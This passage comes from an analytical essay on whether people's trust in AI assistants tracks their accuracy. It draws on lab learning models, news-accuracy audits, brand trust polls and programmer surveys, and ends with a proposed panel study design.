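People learned to correct for an AI that exaggerated or understated its confidence almost as well as they learned to use a standard one. The ECE of their judgements fell in all four groups. These drops are very unlikely to be due to chance, but Li and Steyvers don't report their size. People also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′. In the standard group, d′ rose from about 0.6 to 2.2. In the reversed group, it started at about −0.4, meaning people believed wrong answers more often than right ones, and reached about 1.0.

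The reversed group's average obscures differences among its members. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers built a model with two quantities that change with experience. One is baseline trust, b, and the other is sensitivity to the AI's confidence, w. If the AI reports a confidence of c, the person's estimate v of the chance that it is right follows from

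log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The logarithms turn probabilities into a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. After each answer, the person compares v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and updates both quantities:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and α′ control how much a single result changes the person's mind. Participants began with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.69, so when an AI reported 90% confidence, they gave it about an 89% chance of being right. If that answer is wrong and the learning rates are, for illustration, 0.3 and 0.1, b falls to 0.33 and w to 0.49. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person gives it an 80% chance of being right. A wrong answer at 50% confidence would lower b but leave w unchanged, because it isn't evidence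 about whether the AI is more likely to be right when its confidence is high.

In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while w rose to nearly 3. These averages imply that people initially believed the AI when it reported more than roughly 25% confidence, but by the end believed it only above about two-thirds. The ideal cut-off was 75%, so they were still slightly too trusting. In the reversed group, w had to become negative, and the people who managed this changed w much faster after a wrong answer than those who didn't (learning rates of 0.50 and 0.015, respectively).

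The learning rates also suggest that people do more than punish machines for errors. Wrong answers changed baseline trust more than right ones in the overconfident group (0.46 against 0.29), while right answers had the larger effect in the underconfident group (0.51 against 0.14). People seemed to learn most from whichever result was more informative about the AI they had. The model is an approximation, and its predictions matched people's decisions on 75% of trials.

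### What learning requires

These experiments gave people advantages that ordinary users may lack, most importantly quick feedback. Li and Steyvers gave all their participants this feedback, so the evidence that people need it comes from Jones and colleagues, whose participants stopped tracking accuracy without it.

People also need to see enough errors. Participants in the dots experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in nine minutes. Four answers marked right or wrong are plenty to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, but real assistants differ much less. If one is right 95% of the time and another 85%, a user who sees ten marked answers from the worse one has a 20% chance of seeing no mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 140 marked answers from each. If she learns whether an answer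 was right only one time in ten, she would have to ask each assistant about 1,400 questions.

Finally, the system has to stay the same for long enough. Take a simpler learning rule than the one above:

new trust = old trust + α × (result − old trust)

With α at 0.1, results from before a change of model still make up 35% of a user's trust after ten more marked answers. With α at 0.5, they make up almost nothing, but her trust fluctuates much more. If the assistant's accuracy stays at 90%, her trust will typically be off by about 17 points, compared with 7 points when α is 0.1. Users who adapt slowly enough to avoid overreacting to luck will therefore often be judging a model that the company has already replaced.

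*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites work by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections only partly restored it.

### Feedback in everyday use

Users get good feedback on some everyday questions, such as when a shop closes, because they can check the answer by going there. But Jones and colleagues point out that feedback often comes late, as with financial or dietary advice, or reflects other causes too, as when an applicant doesn't get a job. Users may never get feedback on questions about history or politics. Feedback can also be misleading. Most people with a cold recover within a couple of weeks whether the advice they got was good or useless, and they may credit the assistant.

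Programming looks like the best case for learning from outcomes, because code that fails to run gives its user immediate, frequent feedback that is hard to dispute. But this feedback covers only the errors that stop the program. Code that runs but adds up the wrong column gives no warning. If a user asked two versions of an assistant for 100 programs each and judged them only by whether the programs ran, the user would miss any difference in how often the running programs gave wrong results.

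| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that fail to run | 15 | 0 |
| Programs that run but give wrong results | 5 | 25 |
| Correct programs | 80 | 75 |
| Success rate the user sees | 85% | 100% |

Her trust should rise by 15 points on this evidence, although the assistant has become less reliable. She is responding sensibly to feedback that measures something other than accuracy. Programmers can expose some of the hidden errors by testing code on cases where they already know the right result. Users could do the same with other subjects by occasionally asking questions they can already answer.

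Even good feedback on an assistant's code may be a poor guide to its medical advice. Lee and See describe machine operators who often kept trusting one controller when another failed, so people can judge separate functions separately. Users of an assistant would have to do this for subjects that all share one text box, including subjects on which they never find out whether the assistant was right.

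## Where trust and accuracy are measured for the same task, do they move together?

In an experiment, researchers can give people a reliable or an unreliable assistant and see how their trust changes. To study a whole population, they usually have to compare an opinion poll with someone else's audit. The poll and the audit may cover the same task, the same assistants or the same years, but respondents were rarely thinking of exactly what the auditors assessed.

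### Accurate summaries

The closest match by task is *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a survey the BBC published with the polling company Ipsos in October 2025, when the EBU audit came out. According to the audit's foreword, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of people under 35, "completely trust" AI to produce accurate summaries of information.

Some reports substitute another figure for this one. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that 42% completely trust AI summaries, but in the foreword, 42% is the share of adults who would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* (2025), an announcement from a broadcasters' association, describes the main result using "trust" where the foreword has "completely trust".

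The best accuracy figures to compare with a British survey come from the answers that BBC journalists marked. About 75% of those answers (±6 points) had no significant problem with accuracy. As with the Melbourne results, the 35% is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with this 75%, which is a share of answers.

Suppose that 35% of adults completely trust AI, and that they all give a summary at least a 90% chance of being accurate, while everyone else gives it less. The average could then be as low as

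0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 0 ≈ 32%

or nearly as high as

0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 90 ≈ 94%

The trust–accuracy gap could be anywhere from −43 to +19 points.

The survey does support a narrower conclusion, that about a third of adults seem to have what the foreword calls "misplaced confidence". If 75% of summaries are accurate, anyone who gives a summary at least a 90% chance of being accurate is at least 15 points too trusting, whatever other people think. But this conclusion depends on the word "completely", since someone who merely trusts AI summaries might give them a 70% chance.

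It also depends on the summaries being about as accurate as the answers in the audit. The journalists asked questions such as "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?", which require an assistant to find the facts before summarising them. Condensing an article that the user has pasted in should be easier, but the results may not be much more accurate, as assistants made mistakes even when copying text. Across all the broadcasters, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with them.

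One extra question would make the survey and the audit comparable: "If the assistant you use most summarised 100 news stories, how many of the summaries would be free of errors that could mislead you?" If the average reply were 82, the gap would be +7 points. Pollsters should also keep the old question, because comparing the two answers would show what number people have in mind when they say they trust AI completely.

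Polls of users have the same problem. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, in which 72% of people who use AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who use it for factual questions. Both figures are close to the 80% of answers in the whole EBU audit that had no significant problem with accuracy, but they don't measure how accurate users expect the answers to be. People who say they trust the answers may expect only six in ten to be right, or all ten.

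### ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

If people judge assistants by accuracy, the most accurate products should also be the most trusted. The table compares trust in each brand, from the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, with error rates from three audits.

| | People who trust it | Significant inaccuracies, EBU, 2025 | Any factual error, Forum AI, 2026 | Wrong or outdated voting information, IFPG, 2026 |
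|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 20% | 9% | about 10% |
| Gemini | 18% | 14% | 25% | – |
| Copilot | 12% | 18% | – | about 25% |

In the EBU audit, which is from the same year as the survey, the most trusted assistant made the largest number of significant factual errors. ChatGPT did best in the 2026 audits, which fits the trust figures, but people surveyed in 2025 can't have been responding to models that came out later. Three brands are also too few for a good test. They can be ranked in only six ways, so a ranking by trust would match a ranking by accuracy one time in six by chance.

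Differences in familiarity could explain the whole ranking. Researchers can correct for them by dividing the share of people who trust a brand by the share who have heard of it. If everyone has heard of ChatGPT, its figure stays at 29%. Gemini would match that if 62% of people had heard of it, and Copilot if 41% had. If awareness of either product were lower than that, its corrected figure would be higher than ChatGPT's. This correction is incomplete because many people have heard of an assistant they have never tried. A better survey would ask people who have used both ChatGPT and Gemini how often each is right.

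Fame matters less when a well-known brand is compared with its own past. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) tracks net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. In the United States, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over a year. xAI, which makes Grok, lost the most, 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six points.

Both changes fit some of the audits. Grok had the highest error rate in Forum AI's test. Gemini improved most between the BBC's two rounds of marking. The share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, which is probably too large a fall to be chance, although the BBC marked only about 60 of Gemini's answers in the second round.

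Still, this is weak evidence that Americans noticed the improvement. In the BBC's second round, in mid-2025, Gemini had only caught up with its rivals, all of which had significant accuracy problems in 20% to 29% of their answers. Opinions of a brand also include opinions of its owner, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, divides Americans for reasons unrelated to Grok's answers. Somebody looking for a match between trust and accuracy across ten brands and several audits will usually find one.

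Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini also rose in nearly every market that Morning Consult tracked, with average gains of about five points in Africa, South America and Asia. In the United States, however, Gemini was the only brand with a notable gain. People in these places use much the same models, so a general improvement in accuracy can't explain why trust in ChatGPT rose in most countries but not noticeably in America. The models may have improved more in other languages, where they had more room to improve. Testing that would require audits in those languages from both years.

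### Seventeen countries, 2022 to 2024

The best-known evidence that trust is falling as AI improves comes from the 17 countries in both Melbourne surveys. Language models became much more capable between 2022 and 2024, but the share of people in these countries who called AI trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%.

The change in opinion may be smaller than it sounds, because many people are near the middle of the scale, where a slight shift takes them from trusting to not trusting. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a fall of only 0.18 standard deviations in the average would take the first figure from 63% to 56%, and a fall of 0.23 would take the second from 52% to 43%. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, these falls are about a quarter and a third of a point.

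It is also unclear which accuracy figures to compare with these results. ChatGPT came out after the 2022 survey, so a benchmark of language models covers what people probably had in mind at the end of the period but not at the beginning. The falls are good evidence that public opinion of AI became less favourable, but we can't infer much from them about whether people trusted a particular system less as it became more accurate.

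### Programmers

The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveys programmers every year and asks whether they trust the accuracy of AI tools. This question addresses reliability much more directly than those in most polls. More than 49,000 people took part in 2025, according to *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% | 33% |
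| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |
| Neither | 26% | 21% |
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |

The trust figures come from Rowe's *Survey* (2025), and the 2024 figure for distrust comes from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Only 3% of programmers highly trusted AI output in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives a second pair of trust figures, from Stack Overflow's own analysis, which show a fall from 40% to 29%. Trust fell by 10 or 11 points depending on the pair used, but combining one number from each pair could give a fall of anywhere from 7 to 14 points.

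With so many respondents, chance can hardly explain a ten-point fall, but a change in who responds could. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part and may not represent all developers, and their number has varied between 26,004 and 67,237 a year. If programmers who were frustrated with AI were more likely to fill in the 2025 survey than earlier ones, the survey would have shown a fall in trust even if nobody had changed their mind.

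Coding models improved considerably between the two surveys, but benchmark scores are poorly suited to this question. A benchmark keeps its tasks the same so that scores from different years are comparable, while programmers judge AI on whatever they now use it for. To produce a matching accuracy series, researchers would have to sample the tasks programmers gave to AI each year and have experienced reviewers grade the results. The reviewers should also flag code that runs but does the wrong thing, since ADTmag describes a persistent complaint about output that looks plausible, compiles and still wastes time.

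### Why trust could fall while models improve

A fall in trust can correct earlier overconfidence. Suppose programmers used to think that AI code was right 85% of the time when the true figure was 60%, and now think it is right 75% of the time when the true figure is 70%. Trust has fallen by ten points and accuracy has risen by ten, but the gap between them has shrunk from 25 points to five. Trust is now much better calibrated, though anyone who looked only at the direction of the two changes would conclude that it had stopped tracking reliability. Jones and colleagues saw something similar in the laboratory, where people relied heavily on a new assistant until they had evidence of its mistakes.

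YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* provides some evidence that experience matters. Among Britons who use AI to find facts, 35% of those who seldom or never came across false information rated chatbots at least 6 out of 10 for trust, compared with 21% of those who often did. Seeing errors may not explain the whole difference, since people who already distrust chatbots may check more and so find more errors. Even if it did, raising the share of users who often see errors from 20% to 50% would lower the share who trust chatbots by only about four points, from 32% to 28%. Experience of this kind therefore probably isn't the whole explanation for a ten-point fall.

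People may also have moved on to harder tasks. In this invented example, the assistant improves at every task, but its users still see more failures.

| | Right on easy tasks | Right on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are easy | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 90% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| This year | 95% | 60% | 40% | 74% |

A programmer whose trust fell from 80% to 74% over this period would have judged her own results perfectly. The idea fits what is known about programmers, 47% of whom used AI tools daily by 2025, but the surveys didn't record what they used the tools for.

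Changes in who uses AI probably explain less. The share of programmers who use AI or plan to rose from 76% to 84%. If none of the newcomers trusted AI and 43% of the others still did, the share who trust it would be 76 × 0.43 / 84 ≈ 39%. Newcomers could therefore account for at most four points of the ten-point drop in trust, unless the survey's respondents had also changed in other ways.

Reputation must matter a good deal to the wider public's trust in AI, because many people have little experience with it. According to YouGov, only 3% of Britons who have never used AI consider it a trustworthy source of information, and these non-users can't have based their opinions on their own conversations with it. News coverage is a likely influence. The EBU's widely reported 45% figure came out in October 2025, the same month that trust in the AI industry peaked before softening, according to Morning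 Consult. But there was plenty of other AI news that month, and the timing alone doesn't show that the EBU figure lowered trust.

Trust can also fall because of worries unrelated to accuracy. In Morning Consult's report, people's main concerns about AI are misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy, and only misinformation has much to do with whether answers are right. These worries could easily have lowered the Melbourne figures, which cover safety and privacy as well as ability. They are less likely to explain the programmers' answers, because the programmers were asked specifically about accuracy, though those who fear for their jobs may judge AI's accuracy more harshly.

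For programmers, the most plausible explanation seems to be a correction of earlier overtrust combined with harder tasks. Publicity and other worries probably played a larger part for the public. These surveys can't show how much each factor contributed, because the pollsters didn't record how accurate the AI's answers to their respondents had been.

Better accuracy might do little for trust as long as people choose assistants for other reasons. In the survey Simon describes, 64% of users gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% said they get more reliable information from it than from other sources.

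### A study that measures both

To measure trust and accuracy together, researchers could recruit a nationally representative sample of about 3,000 adults and ask them to share the questions they ask AI assistants over two weeks. After removing personal details, the researchers would draw 600 questions at random, so that the sample reflects how often people ask each kind of question. They would exclude questions whose answers can't be marked right or wrong, such as whether to leave a husband, but report how many there were.

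Two specialists would mark each answer without knowing which model wrote it, and a third would settle disagreements. An answer would pass if it had no error that could mislead the reader, and the panel members would know this standard. If about 75% of the 600 answers passed, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points.

Each panel member would first estimate how many answers in 100 the assistant gets right. She would then read 20 answers and state a probability p that each one is right. A prize can give her a reason to state what she really believes. The researchers pick a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is below p, she wins the prize if the answer is right. Otherwise she enters a lottery in which her chance of winning is x. If she really believes that the answer has a probability q of being right, she expects to win with probability

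pq + (1 − p²)/2

The chance of winning is highest when p equals q, so people do best by reporting what they believe. But the advantage is small. Someone who believes 70% but says 90% lowers her chance of winning only from 74.5% to 72.5%, so the prize should be large enough to make people care about the difference.

She would also decide what to do with 20 other answers. Acting on a right answer earns her $1, and acting on a wrong one costs her $2. She can also pay 20 cents to check an answer before deciding, or ignore it and neither gain nor lose. If q is the probability that an answer is right, acting without checking earns 3q − 2 dollars on average, and checking first earns q − 0.2. To earn the most on average, she should act unchecked when q is above 90%, check when it is between 20% and 90%, and ignore the answer when it is lower. If she puts q at 70% but acts without checking, either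 her behaviour shows more trust than her estimate does, or the effort of checking deters her as well as the 20-cent fee.

When a new model comes out, the researchers would give it to a random half of the panel, behind the same interface, and leave the other half with the old one. Several weeks later, after people had had time to use it, they would repeat all the measurements. These results are hypothetical:

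| | New model: before | New model: after | Old model: before | Old model: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 75% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Average probability people give | 80% | 79% | 80% | 72% |
| Trust–accuracy gap | +5 | −11 | +5 | −3 |
| Share of wrong answers acted on unchecked | 72% | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| Wrong answers acted on, per 100 answers | 18 | 8 | 18 | 17 |

A pollster who followed only the people with the new model would report that trust slipped by a point while accuracy rose by 15. But trust fell by eight points among people whose model hadn't changed, perhaps because of a scandal in the news. The effect of the better model is the difference between the two changes:

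(79 − 80) − (72 − 80) = 7 points

Trust therefore rose by 7/15, or about 0.47 points, for each point of accuracy gained. This was only about half the increase needed to match the gain in accuracy, and people ended up trusting the new model too little. They acted on a larger share of its mistakes than before, but on fewer than half as many mistakes in total, because the model made fewer.

The same study could help separate the explanations for falling trust. Because the panel stays the same, new users couldn't cause the decline, though the researchers would have to track who drops out. If half the questions stayed the same in every round and the panel supplied new ones for the other half, harder tasks would show up as lower accuracy on the new questions. If people were correcting their overtrust, trust would fall mainly among those whose estimates began well above the accuracy of the answers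 they received. A separate question about sharing personal information would show whether privacy worries were growing while estimates of accuracy stayed the same. To compare countries, the researchers could add anchoring vignettes to any questions that don't ask for a percentage.

A panel of 3,000 is large enough to make a null result informative. If a typical person's average estimate moves by about 20 points between rounds for reasons particular to that person, comparing two groups of 1,500 gives an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. If accuracy improves by 15 points, that effect is a slope of about 0.14 points in the estimate per point of accuracy.

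The hardest part would be matching the interface people normally use. Researchers can swap models freely only in their own app, where the assistant may search the web differently and lack the memory of past conversations that people are used to. An AI company could run the study inside its own product, but it would have to let outsiders choose the questions, mark the answers and publish the results.
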